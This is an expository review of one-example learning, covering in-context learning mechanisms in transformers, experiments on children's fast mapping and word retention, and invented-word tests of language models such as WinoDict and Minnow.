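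$$v_{\text{prompt}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The fit was close, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. When the researchers inserted the sum into a prompt without demonstrations, it restored most of the accuracy that the full function vector did. The sum also fitted well when they prevented information from passing between the examples. A single example thus seems to produce its own version of the task vector, and further examples add to it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations.

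The examples do not all count equally, because some fit more than one task. For instance, "put → put" could show the past tense or simple copying, while "go → went" can only show the past tense. In one experiment with ten past-tense demonstrations, three were unambiguous. These three received 32% of the heads' attention to the examples when information could not pass between the examples, about their equal share, and 61% when it could. A model that has read several examples can thus give more weight to the informative ones, which is impossible with only one example.

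### One example as one step of gradient descent

The accounts so far identify parts of the network. Another proposal is that the calculation the network performs when reading examples works like gradient descent, the method of small corrections that developers use in training.

The simplest case is a rule that predicts a number by multiplying each part of an input by a coefficient and adding up the results, $\hat{y} = w \cdot x$. Given one example, an input $x_1$ with its answer $y_1$, the squared error is:

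$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w \cdot x_1 - y_1)^2$$

The gradient is the direction in which this error rises fastest, $(w \cdot x_1 - y_1)\,x_1$. A step of gradient descent subtracts the gradient multiplied by a learning rate $\eta$. If the coefficients all start at zero, the gradient is $-y_1 x_1$, so after one step:

$$w = \eta\, y_1 x_1$$

The prediction for a new input $x_q$ is then:

$$\hat{y}_q = \eta\, y_1\,(x_1 \cdot x_q)$$

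If $x_1 = (1, 0)$, $y_1 = 2$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the step changes the coefficients from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$. For $x_q = (0.6, 0.8)$, the product $x_1 \cdot x_q$ is 0.6, so the prediction is 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 0.6.

An attention head can produce the same number without changing any weights. Let the key be $x_1$, the value $\eta y_1$ and the query $x_q$. A linear attention head, which uses the matching scores directly without softmax, outputs $\eta\, y_1 (x_1 \cdot x_q)$. Matching networks weight examples by similarity in much the same way.

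A single example can fit more than one rule. In this calculation, the true coefficients could be $(2, 0)$ or $(2, 3)$. Both fit the example perfectly because its second number was zero, so it gave no information about the second coefficient. For the new input, the first pair gives 1.2 and the second gives 3.6.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one linear attention layer can carry out a full gradient step for any number of examples. They then trained such a layer on thousands of random linear regression problems, each with ten examples, to see whether it would learn this solution. Its predictions nearly matched those of one gradient step with a well-chosen learning rate. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched the ones the researchers had worked out by hand. It also made the same errors as gradient descent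 when the inputs were larger than those in training.

Networks with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, but an improved version of gradient descent matched them. In most of these experiments, each token contained both an input and its answer, which doesn't happen in text. When the researchers put them in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to copy each answer into the token for its input in the first layer, then perform one gradient step in the second. The copying closely resembles what a previous-token head does.

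In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) independently reached a similar conclusion. Their construction uses a chain of layers, including feed-forward networks, for a single step of gradient descent. Trained transformers performed as well as models fitted by gradient descent, but von Oswald and colleagues point out that it isn't clear that training finds weights like those in the construction.

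### Objections to the gradient-descent account

Von Oswald and colleagues limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the results don't carry over to real language models. They point out that the small networks were trained directly to learn from examples, unlike language models, and that the weights in the mathematical constructions have properties that real models' weights lack. When they compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a model trained on natural text, the two behaved inconsistently across datasets and numbers of examples, and reacted differently to the order of the examples.

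Gradient descent may be the wrong description even for regression. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which uses both the slope of the error and how that slope changes. First- and second-order methods are hard to tell apart with one example and one layer, because many of them give answers that differ only in scale.

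Wang and colleagues' results suggest another difference from the gradient formula, in which an example counts for more when its input resembles the new one. In the language models they tested, the function-vector heads favoured examples that made the task clear. The researchers attribute the mismatch partly to the theory's focus on continuous problems such as regression, whereas most tests on language models involve a choice among separate tasks.

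### Context as a rank-one change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues avoid the restriction to regression by asking what change to the weights would have the same effect as the context. Let $a$ be the vector that the attention layer produces for the current token without the example, and $a'$ the vector it produces with the example. The difference, $\delta = a' - a$, is the example's effect on this output.

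The feed-forward network begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix of weights, $W$. We want a change $\Delta W$ that gives the same result without the example:

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a'$$

Subtracting $Wa$ from both sides leaves $\Delta W\, a = W\delta$. Provided that $a$ is not zero, one solution is:

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying the change by $a$ confirms this, because $a^{T}a$ equals $\lVert a \rVert^2$ and cancels, leaving $W\delta$. The change is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, so its rows are all multiples of one row, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Dherin and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries.

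For example, suppose that the attention output is $a = (1, 0)$ without the example and $a' = (1, 1)$ with it:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original weights turn $a'$ into $(3, 7)$, and the changed weights turn $a$ into $(3, 7)$ as well, so the rest of the feed-forward network computes the same result in both cases.

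Real transformer blocks also have a skip connection, which carries the attention output past the feed-forward network. To reproduce the context's effect in these blocks, the researchers had to add a vector to the block's output as well as change $W$. When they made both changes in every layer of a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, its output without the context matched its output with the context to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for the type of block in Google's Gemma language models.

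The formula is exact, but it can't show that a model has learned anything useful. It holds for any text in the context and any weights, even those of an untrained network, so an irrelevant sentence corresponds to a rank-one change just as a good example does. The network never computes $\Delta W$, which is only a different way of describing the same output.

The change also depends on the token that the model is processing. A real edit to the weights would be the same for every later question, but in general no single $\Delta W$ can replace an example for all of them. Dherin and colleagues found that one fixed change, fitted to up to 100 different questions, gave a good approximation on new ones, but they tested this only in a one-layer network on regression tasks.

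They also rewrite the changes caused by successive tokens as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this is partly algebra, because any series of additions can be written that way. Their comparison with actual training is more informative. In their regression experiments, the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as real gradient steps on the same examples and reduced the error at a similar rate. When they replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the implied changes did not settle as the context grew. They offer this as a reason recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning, which would fit the failures in the character experiments.

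### Which accounts are compatible

Most of these accounts can be true of the same model. The rank-one formula holds whatever the attention heads are doing, so it fits all the other accounts equally well. Dherin and colleagues point out that the extra vector the formula needs for a skip connection has the same form as a function vector. Induction heads and function-vector heads coexist, and either could contribute to the predictions that the Bayesian account describes.

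Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that an induction head could be a special case of learning by gradient descent. The one-example formula illustrates this if $x_1 \cdot x_q$ is 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 when they differ. With $\eta = 1$, the formula then copies the stored answer for a repeated token and returns zero for any other.

The gradient-descent and function-vector accounts conflict if each claims to explain most in-context learning, or if gradient descent is meant to describe literally how a language model handles a task like translation. When the answer is a vector that stands for a word, one step of gradient descent from zero weights can only return a scaled copy of the example's answer. Given "sea → mer", it could not translate "bread" as "pain". A function vector more plausibly explains how one example gets the model to use a word it already knows.

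## Fast mapping in children, and how much of it lasts

A child who hears a new word once has to work out what it refers to and then remember the pairing, because a child has no prompt to reread. By about 18 months, children are good at working out what a new word refers to. Many researchers took this as a sign that the children had learned the word, but later experiments found that young children often forget it within minutes.

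### The word "chromium"

The term "fast mapping" comes from research that Carey and Bartlett (1978) describe in *Acquiring a Single New Word*. They wanted to know what a child learns from hearing a word once in ordinary conversation, with no teaching. They chose "chromium" as the name for olive green and asked nursery-school teachers to use it during a normal activity. While setting up for snacks, for example, a teacher might point out two trays to a child and say, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The child could tell from the contrast with red that the word named a colour, but could also fetch the right tray without paying attention to the new word.

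The main experiment involved 19 children aged from three years to three years ten months. Seven to ten days after the single introduction, a research assistant gave them four tasks. They sorted coloured strips of paper into matching boxes, named the colour olive, picked out "the chromium one" from nine colours, and said which words on a list were colours. The list included "chromium" and a nonsense word, "tearval", so a child who said yes to everything got no credit. Ten weeks later the teachers used the word "chromium" twice more, and the assistant repeated the tasks.

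After the single introduction, eight of the 19 children picked olive as the chromium colour. If they had guessed among the nine colours, about two would have picked it. But six of 20 children who had never heard the word also picked olive in the same task, perhaps because it looked odd beside the others. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The other tasks give somewhat better evidence of learning. One child called olive "crum", and four of the eight children who understood the question about colour words said that "chromium" was a colour and "tearval" was not.

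After the second round, eight children showed no sign of learning, and two more may have learned nothing. Two seemed to know that olive had its own name but couldn't recall it. Three knew that "chromium" was a colour word, and perhaps which colour, but still called olive by its old name. Two treated "chromium" as another word for green, although one of them had got everything right after the first exposure. Another child picked olive correctly but had forgotten the name. Only one child had learned the word fully, and by then he had heard it three times from his teacher, as well as in the tests.

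This experiment therefore does not prove that children learn a word fully from one exposure. Carey and Bartlett used "fast mapping" for a first step that captures only a small part of what there is to know about a word. A long "extended mapping" follows, over many more encounters. Later papers sometimes overstate the success of the first step. Kucker and Samuelson (2010), in *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*, write that a week later most of the children still linked "chromium" with some form of green. Even counting a near miss, only nine of the 19 did so after one exposure, compared with seven of the 20 who had never heard the word.

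### Choosing an object and remembering its name

Thirty years later, Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, tested whether children could choose the right object for a new name and, separately, whether they remembered the name. They showed two-year-olds two familiar objects and a new one, and asked for one of them by name. When the name was new, the children chose the new object 69% of the time, about twice the one-in-three rate expected by chance. Five minutes later, the researchers showed them three of the new objects, two that had been named and one that had not, and asked for one by name. The children did no better than chance, again one in three.

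The children heard eight new names, as Spiegel and Halberda (2011) note in *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds*, and that may have been too much to remember. But a shorter version with one new name gave much the same result. Twelve of 20 children chose the right object at first, and only three of those 12 could find it again after five minutes.

Two-year-olds did remember some names when they had more help. In one condition, after the child chose, the experimenter lifted the right object, pointed to it and named it again, and the children then remembered the first four names they had heard. *The right thing at the right time* (Axelsson, Churchley and Horst, 2012) tested which part of this helped, using 48 two-year-olds in four groups of 12. Children remembered the names if a light flashed under the object while the experimenter named it, but not if she only pointed to it. The researchers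 suggest that children look at the familiar objects to rule them out, which leaves less attention for the new one.

Previous experience with the objects also helped. Kucker and Samuelson let some two-year-olds handle the new objects for a minute or so before the naming began. Of the 13 who then chose correctly, ten still remembered which object had the name five minutes later. Among children who had instead heard the new words in advance, six of 18 remembered, the rate expected from guessing. The groups were small, but a second group that handled the objects did almost as well (ten of 14 remembered). These children apparently found it easier to attach a name to an object they had already explored.

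### Forgetting over weeks

Older children remember better at first, but they also forget. In *Fast mapping across time*, Vlach and Sandhofer (2012) tested 54 three-year-olds and 54 university students with a game about measuring ten objects, six of them unfamiliar. The experimenter named one of the six in passing: "Let's measure the koba." Later, a different experimenter put out all ten objects and asked for the koba. A random guess would be right one time in ten, or one in six for someone who ruled out the familiar objects.

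The researchers tested 18 children and 18 adults immediately, the same number after a week, and the same number after a month. Most of the children and nearly all of the adults answered correctly when tested immediately. Both groups did significantly worse after a week and after a month, and most of the decline came early, as in other studies of memory.

Retention was much better in an earlier experiment with a very similar game. Holland, Simpson and Riggs (2015), in *Young children retain fast mapped object labels better than shape, color and texture words*, describe how Markson and Bloom (1997) taught three- and four-year-olds and adults either that an object was a "koba" or that it was the thing "my uncle gave me". A month later, both age groups still recognised the object in either case. But when the researchers had shown participants where to put a sticker, the children performed at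 chance after a month. Since children remembered a spoken fact as well as a name, the lasting memory was not specific to word learning.

Vlach and Sandhofer suggest that many earlier studies found little forgetting because their methods included aids to memory. They tested this with 162 more three-year-olds. The experimenter told every child that the object was special before naming it. One group had only this aid, a second also heard the name six times, and a third heard the name six times and said it aloud. Only the group with all three aids showed no significant forgetting over the month. That group had 18 children at each delay, so some forgetting could have gone undetected. No group said the name aloud without the other two aids, so we can't tell whether that would have been enough by itself.

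Retention also depends on the kind of word. Holland and colleagues tested 354 three- and four-year-olds with sets of two familiar and three unfamiliar items. "Koba" named an object for some children, and a colour, shape or texture for others. The table shows what percentage of the children who chose correctly at first also picked the right item later. Each figure is based on 33 to 44 children, and chance is 33%.

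| What "koba" named | After five minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 71 | 58 |
| Colour | 60 | 37 |
| Shape | 76 | 36 |
| Texture | 49 | 36 |

After a week, children did better than chance only on the names of objects. Carey and Bartlett had therefore tested a kind of word that is hard to remember long-term, and their weak results may not apply to names like "cup".

Axelsson and colleagues point out a weakness in earlier studies that all the "koba" experiments share. If an experimenter names only one of several new objects, a child can pass the test by remembering which object got special attention rather than its name. This strategy no longer worked when Horst and Samuelson named several objects. Their harder test may explain part of the gap between their results and those with older children, but age probably matters too. The review *Slowing Down Fast Mapping* (Kucker, McMurray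 and Samuelson, 2015) describes another study in which 24-month-olds failed to remember a new name after a short delay but 30-month-olds succeeded.

### What a child brings to one exposure

A single use of a new word fits many meanings. A child who hears "koba" while looking at a blue toy might take it to mean the toy, its colour, one of its parts or what somebody is doing with it. Children use what they already know to narrow down the possibilities.

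Children work out what a new word refers to partly from the names they already know. Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word learning strategy*, found that 17-month-olds who heard a new word looked away from a familiar object and towards a new one. Researchers disagree about why. Children might reason that a speaker who meant a familiar object, such as a car, would have used its name, or they might simply connect new words with new things. Kucker and colleagues cite an experiment in which two-year-olds chose the object a word referred to based only on how new the objects were, so novelty can be enough. But Halberda also found that children looked at the familiar objects before settling on the new one, which suggests that they were ruling them out.

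Other people also make the task easier. Adults often hold up a single object as they name it, or name what the child is already looking at. Children also turn to what the speaker is holding. A toddler's short arms help too, because they keep a held object close, where it blocks the view of other objects.

Children can use grammar to work out what kind of meaning a new word has. In the experiment by Holland and colleagues, children who heard "the blue koba" could tell that "koba" named the object, while those who heard "the koba pen" could tell that it described the pen.

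Children also tend to assume that a new word names a whole object rather than a part, and that other things of the same shape share the name. This attention to shape seems to be partly learned. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002), 17-month-olds repeatedly played with unfamiliar objects and heard their names over nine weeks. Smith and colleagues argue that learning names trains children to notice shape, which makes later names easier to learn.

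Learning can be slow without such preparation, as it is with children's first colour words. Carey and Bartlett describe a study by Rice of 11 children who knew no colour words. The children took an average of 85 trials to learn to say "red" when asked about red objects, and after 1,000 trials four of them still couldn't tell "red" and "green" apart. Yet in the "chromium" experiment, children who knew only a few colour words did as well as those who knew nine or more. Children may need to know at least one colour word before they can learn another quickly.

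### One guess or many weak associations

Even with these clues, a child will often be unsure what a new word means. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) showed adults 40-second videos of parents talking to infants, with the sound off except for a beep or nonsense word in place of one of the parent's words. In about 90% of the videos, viewers had little idea what the word was. Learners must therefore combine information from several encounters with a word, and researchers disagree about how.

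On one view, a learner guesses one meaning for a new word, remembers it and checks it the next time the word comes up. If the guess fails, the learner replaces it. Trueswell, Medina and colleagues (2013), in *Propose but verify*, tested this with 15 university students, who heard 12 invented words five times each. Each time, they saw five pictures and clicked on the one they thought the word meant. One picture always showed the right kind of object, and no other kind appeared with that word more than twice.

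Suppose "zud" means bear, but a student clicks on a door. If the student is also keeping track of the other objects, a bear in the next set of pictures should look familiar, and the student should tend to choose it. But after a wrong guess, students chose correctly only about one time in five, which is chance, and they did not look more at the right picture. They did better than chance only after a correct guess. Trueswell and colleagues concluded that the students were not keeping track of the other objects. They reached the same conclusion when they cut the choice to two pictures on some trials, so that a student who guessed wrong had only one other object to remember.

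The opposing view is that word learning is gradual. McMurray, Horst and Samuelson (2012), in *Word learning emerges from the interaction of online referent selection...*, distinguish choosing a referent in the moment from learning the word. When a child hears "cup" with a cup and a shoe on the table, possible meanings compete until one is selected, and the child acts on it. Meanwhile, the word's links with both objects grow slightly stronger. Over many encounters with the word, the cup is present more often than the shoe, so the link with the cup strengthens and the link with the shoe fades.

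This explains why two-year-olds can choose the right object and then forget its name. Choosing only requires comparing the objects in view, and one encounter does little to strengthen the link between the name and the object. Kucker and colleagues add that slow learning is useful because many words have several meanings. "Chicken" can mean a bird, a food or an insult, so it would be a mistake to settle on one meaning after hearing the word once.

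The two-year-olds' forgetting is a problem for the single-guess view, at least at that age, because a child can't check a guess she has forgotten, and everyday encounters with a rare word may be days apart. But a gradual learner should remember something about the alternatives, and Trueswell and colleagues found no trace of this in adults. Their test may have missed associations too weak to affect a click or a glance, though the gradual view becomes hard to test if the associations can always be too weak to detect. Their experiments also used adults and pictures of familiar things, so they can't settle how a toddler learns the name of something new. Yurovsky and Frank (2015) describe evidence on both sides and propose an account that combines the two views.

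### Which of the four questions the studies answer

These studies are strongest on how long learning lasts, because researchers tested children after delays ranging from five minutes to a month. They also controlled novelty well, since most used invented words and, in the laboratory studies of two-year-olds, parents confirmed which objects were new to their child.

The evidence that the example itself caused the learning is weaker. The comparison group in the "chromium" experiment showed how many children would pick olive without having heard the word. Most later studies instead compared children's choices with chance, which doesn't show whether the children remembered the object's name or only that it had received attention.

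Most of the retention tests provide little evidence about whether children can extend a word to new objects, because they used the same objects as the naming session. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that a child who passed the colour test after five minutes might have linked "koba" to one particular pen, without knowing that the word named a colour.

Other experiments do test whether children extend a new word to other objects, though usually after more than one exposure. Preissler and Carey (2004) taught two-year-olds the word "whisk" by repeatedly naming a picture of one. When the children then saw the picture beside a real whisk, they took the word to mean the real one. A second experiment ruled out that they would choose any new object over a picture. Vlach and Sandhofer describe a study in which children heard the same name for several objects of one kind. Three minutes later, they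 were better at applying the name to a new object of that kind if the examples had come 30 seconds apart rather than one right after another. The researchers suggest that the pauses let children forget details that differed between the objects, while each new example reminded them of the features the objects shared.

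## Invented words as a test for language models

Researchers test both children and language models with invented words, such as "koba", because the learner can't already know them. But a model can sometimes get the right answer without learning the word, so these tests need careful controls.

### What can give the answer away

Spelling can hint at meaning. Several English words beginning with "gl", such as "glitter" and "glow", relate to shining, so a reader might guess that an invented "gl" word does too. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) reused an experiment in which Italian speakers saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, such as "enfi" and "mavinchi", was closer to it in meaning. The predictions of fastText, a program that represents a word by the letter sequences in it, matched people's choices 66% of the time,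 compared with 50% for guessing. Five language models matched them 49% to 59% of the time, and only one did significantly better than chance, with just one of two prompts. These models seem less sensitive to such hints than people are. Stronger hints may still help, since *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can use a word's form to guess its meaning.

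Language models also receive an invented word in pieces, because it is too rare to have its own token. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o receives "mesetta" as "mes" and "etta", and "etta" is a real Italian ending that means "small". The invented word "silargloipe" becomes four pieces, none of which hints at a meaning. One invented word can therefore give a model more clues to its meaning than another, even if both look equally meaningless to the experimenter.

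Some invented words are no longer new. Linguists have used "wug" since the 1950s, when it named a bird-like creature in a test for children. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced "untrammeled" with "wug" in a sentence about someone who preferred the wilderness to city life. When asked to define "wug", Llama-3 8B answered "a small, furry animal".

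A less obvious problem is that an invented word may have a meaning the model already knows. If "plest" means "to be scared of", the model only has to treat it as another word for "fear".

### Training a model to learn words

Wang and colleagues developed Minnow, a method that gives a model practice in learning words. Each training episode contains five sentences that use the same uncommon word, and a placeholder token replaces the word throughout. For "ski", the model might read "Susie learned to ___ last winter" and then a sentence about people who ___ on tall, snowy mountains. The model still predicts the text token by token as usual, but it can predict the later sentences better if it has worked out the placeholder's meaning from the earlier ones.

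The same placeholder stands for a different word in the next episode, so the model can't succeed by storing one meaning for it. Santoro and colleagues shuffled their character labels between episodes for the same reason. In meta-learning terms, the model trains on thousands of words in the outer loop and works out one word from its context in the inner loop.

The researchers trained small networks, with about 87 million and 103 million weights, on two collections of text. CHILDES, which contains transcripts of adults talking to children, supplied 5.8 million tokens. BabyLM, which adds children's books, adult conversation and Wikipedia, supplied 7.8 million. Both amounts are close to what a child hears in a year, though the networks went through the text 30 times.

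The main test used words that the small networks had never seen. For each of four new words, the network read four study sentences. It then had to decide which word belonged in a further sentence, $q$. The researchers calculated how probable $q$ was after each set of study sentences and took the highest value as the network's choice:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\; p\left(q \mid x_1^{(c)}, x_2^{(c)}, x_3^{(c)}, x_4^{(c)}\right)$$

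Here $x_1^{(c)}$ to $x_4^{(c)}$ are the study sentences for word $c$. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 25%.

| Model | CHILDES | BabyLM |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained with Minnow | 72 | 77 |
| Llama-3 8B, with "dax" as the new word | 71 | 78 |
| Llama-3 8B, with the new word deleted | 58 | 70 |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned with Minnow | 79 | 87 |

The small networks did about as well as Llama-3 8B, which had been trained on far more text but not on this task. However, the third row shows how much of the test a model can pass without learning a word. A sentence about snow probably belongs with other sentences about mountains, whatever word is missing. Llama-3 8B scored far above chance from such similarities alone, and including the word added only 13 points on CHILDES and 8 on BabyLM. Part of that gain may have come from an introductory line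 about "a new word" that appeared only in the version with "dax". Wang and colleagues don't report the same control for the small networks, so it is unclear how much of those networks' scores came from learning the words.

### Fine-tuning two tokens

The last row of the table comes from a version of Llama-3 8B that the researchers fine-tuned, meaning they trained the existing model further. They changed only the embeddings of two tokens, the placeholder and a separator that marks the end of each sentence. Each token has an input embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when the model reads it, and an output embedding, the list the model uses to predict it. The researchers trained these four lists and froze the rest of the model.

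This raised accuracy by 8 or 9 points. Four lists of numbers can't hold much knowledge about thousands of words, so most of the necessary ability must already have been in the model. The trained placeholder probably signals the model to infer a word's meaning from the surrounding sentences, much as a function vector can trigger an ability without supplying the answer. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) instead trains a new embedding for each concept, which stores the new word's meaning in the weights.

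Part of the improvement may arise because "dax" fits poorly in some sentences. The word doesn't change its ending, so replacing a verb with it can produce a sentence like "She dax at the group". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this could mislead the original model and make it look worse than it is.

### Learning from exactly one sentence

In a different test, the model had one study sentence for each of two new words. For example, "A ___ needs two people" shows that the first word is a noun, and "She ___ at the group" shows that the second is a verb. The model then had to choose which word fitted a sentence on a different topic, such as "The colonel ___ us to a hotel", so it couldn't find the answer by matching topics.

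Llama-3 8B got 64% right, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning raised this to 83%. The small BabyLM network scored 77%, but its vocabulary lacked many of the other words in the test. An "unknown" marker replaced those words, which may have made the task easier. The small CHILDES network distinguished verbs from adjectives 92% of the time but verbs from adverbs only 38% of the time, worse than guessing.

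One sentence can thus be enough for a model to infer a word's part of speech. The test used 200 new sentences for each pair of categories but only one study sentence for each category in the pair, so other study sentences might have produced quite different scores.

The models also had to define a word after seeing it in one sentence. Fine-tuning brought their definitions closer to the reference definitions, raising a 100-point measure of overlap from 14.9 to 18.7 on one set of words and from 11.0 to 16.3 on words from the Oxford Dictionary. GPT-4o rated the fine-tuned model's definition better for 39% of words in the first set and the original model's better for 29%, with ties for the rest. For the version of Llama-3 8B trained to follow instructions, the fine-tuned model's advantage was only 37% to 33%, and it reversed when the models generated text with some randomness.

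The better definitions capture the main idea but miss details. In one example, a collector disappoints the seller of an antique watch by calling it a "swiz". The fine-tuned model inferred that the word means "a thing that is not genuine or authentic", which misses the intent to deceive implied by the reference definition, "a deception or trick".

However, the hidden words in this test were real, so a model could guess the missing word and define it without learning anything new. For example, one sentence described the gentle hum of an air conditioner during a nap, with "soothing" removed.

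### Definitions and changed meanings

GPT-3 wrote sentences using invented words such as "farduddle", but there was no rule for scoring them. *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) supplied one by adapting a well-known kind of pronoun puzzle. One of its 496 items defines "to plest" as to be scared of something or want to avoid it, and continues: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they plested violence." The model has to decide whether "they" means the councilmen or the demonstrators, and here the answer is the councilmen. In a matching item, the verb is "sparned", meaning "publicly recommended", and the answer is the demonstrators. A model that always chooses the likelier group will therefore get one of the two wrong.

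The models tested were GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The table shows the percentage of puzzles the largest PaLM model answered correctly with five solved puzzles in the prompt. The puzzles came from two collections, Winograd and WinoGrande.

| Key word in the puzzle | Winograd | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word, no information | 52 | 52 |
| Invented word with a definition | 79 | 69 |
| Invented word with a synonym | 88 | 78 |
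| Familiar word with a new definition | 76 | 60 |
| The original word | 96 | 86 |

The first row shows that the invented words alone provided no clues. With a definition, the model scored much higher than chance but much lower than with the original word. Ten volunteers, who had no solved examples, got 92% and 83% right with the invented words. New meanings for familiar words were harder for the model, presumably because the old meanings interfered.

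PaLM scored 66% on the Winograd items with no solved puzzles as examples, 75% with one and 79% with five. It received the new word's definition once in every case, so the gains came from learning how to do the puzzle.

The definition also came after the sentence, and the model's choice depended partly on how probable the definition was after each possible reading of "they". A correct choice is therefore less direct evidence of learning a word than correctly using the word after reading its definition. When the definition came first, accuracy fell to 72% and 63%.

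In *MAGNIFICO*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) tested new meanings in the more practical task of turning questions about a database into code. For example, "overpaid" might mean earning more than 30,000. They expressed each of 18 meanings with a fitting English word, a random string of letters, or an English word that suggested the opposite. To separate difficulty with the new word from difficulty with databases, they divided each model's accuracy on questions using the word by its accuracy on the same questions with the meaning written out.

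Models generally did best with fitting words and worst with misleading ones. However, a fitting word can reveal part of the answer. For example, "prevalent" stood for "most frequent", which is close to its usual meaning.

On a subset of eight meanings, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept 91% of its usual accuracy when the prompt explained the new meaning of a fitting, familiar word, and 86% when it explained the meaning of a random string. When the explanation came up within a conversation of at least 2,000 tokens, the model kept 85% and 88%, respectively. The familiar word lost its advantage, perhaps because a model is more likely to rely on a word's ordinary meaning when the new one is mentioned only in passing. All the models struggled more when a question contained two new meanings, and most almost always failed.

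### Tests of models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models pass some of these tests easily. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash each scored 40 out of 40 when using context sentences to tell whether invented verbs were about giving things or about moving with someone. *Dancing with Deer* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly interpreted new uses of ten invented expressions after reading their definitions. One was "to teleport Odysseus", which the model explained as taking an efficient shortcut that misses the point of a task. Anyone who knows that the Odyssey is about a long journey could guess much of that meaning without a definition.

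Defining a word from one use is harder. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026), in *KoAGE*, tested 21 models on real Korean words and separated those that appeared before each model's cutoff, the date when its training text ends, from those that appeared later. The table shows the results for the later words, in percent. In the last column, the models chose among four options to fill a gap in a sentence.

| Model | Definition from the word alone | Definition with one sentence | Choice of word |
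|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.5 | 41.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.2 | 41.8 | 86.4 |
| Average of 13 commercial models | 11.1 | 31.2 | 83.3 |

One sentence added about 20 points on average, but the models still failed to define most of the words fully. Choosing a word was much easier than defining one, so a multiple-choice test can make a model's grasp of a new word look better than it is. Only 237 of the 4,271 words in the collection date from 2025 or 2026, so the scores for the newest models are less certain.

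Real new words also contain clues that a random string would not. Many new Korean words combine parts of existing words, and models may have used those parts to define some of them without seeing them in a sentence. Some words may also have been in use before the earliest date the researchers found, so a model could have read them in training.

*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) tested what models infer about invented things from a single sentence. A speaker who says "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies that wugs are leafy vegetables, as does one who says "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes". Each sentence contains two invented words, and the researchers swapped them across items, so a model couldn't succeed by linking the property to the only new word or by favouring one of the two.

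The 17 open models generally beat chance on sentences with "because" but not on those with "although". Models with extra training in reasoning did better, but they struggled with "although" too. All the models improved when real things replaced the invented ones, but they improved least on the "although" sentences. The main difficulty in those sentences is apparently the logic of "although", so a low score on them doesn't necessarily mean a model can't learn about a wug.

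### A new concept or a new label

Most of these tests don't show whether a model has learned a new concept or only a new name for a concept it already had. The "plest" puzzle is easy for a model that works out that the definition means "fear" and then treats "plest" as a synonym. PaLM must sometimes have failed to do this, because it scored about 10 points higher when it was given the synonym instead of the definition. But that difference doesn't show that PaLM formed new concepts in the cases it got right.

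Eisenschlos and colleagues added 20 items about ideas that have no single English word, to try to rule out that models were just substituting a familiar word for the new one. One came from the Spanish "estrenar", which can mean wearing a piece of clothing for the first time. Given five solved puzzles as examples, PaLM scored 76%, similar to its results on the main test, and the researchers concluded that it was probably not relying on substitution. But the "estrenar" item doesn't support this conclusion. The model has to choose whether a speaker who can't wait to "estrenar" her new dress loves or hates it, and it would correctly choose "loves" if it replaced the verb with "wear".

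*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that a known concept can compete with a new label. The researchers gave Llama-3 70B a description of an ordinary thing with an arbitrary label, then repeated the description and asked for the word. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added descriptions of other things with their correct words, it increasingly gave the ordinary word instead. The model evidently recognised the thing from its description, and the other examples suggested that the task called for an ordinary word. An induction head could copy the label without a new concept.

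Images can show a model something that has no name. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) created pictures of 30 known objects, 30 combinations, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 completely unfamiliar objects. They gave each one an invented name and showed it once to a model, along with other labelled pictures. The five models, which included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used the invented names least for known objects and most for unfamiliar ones. Young children similarly look for an unfamiliar object when they hear a new word.

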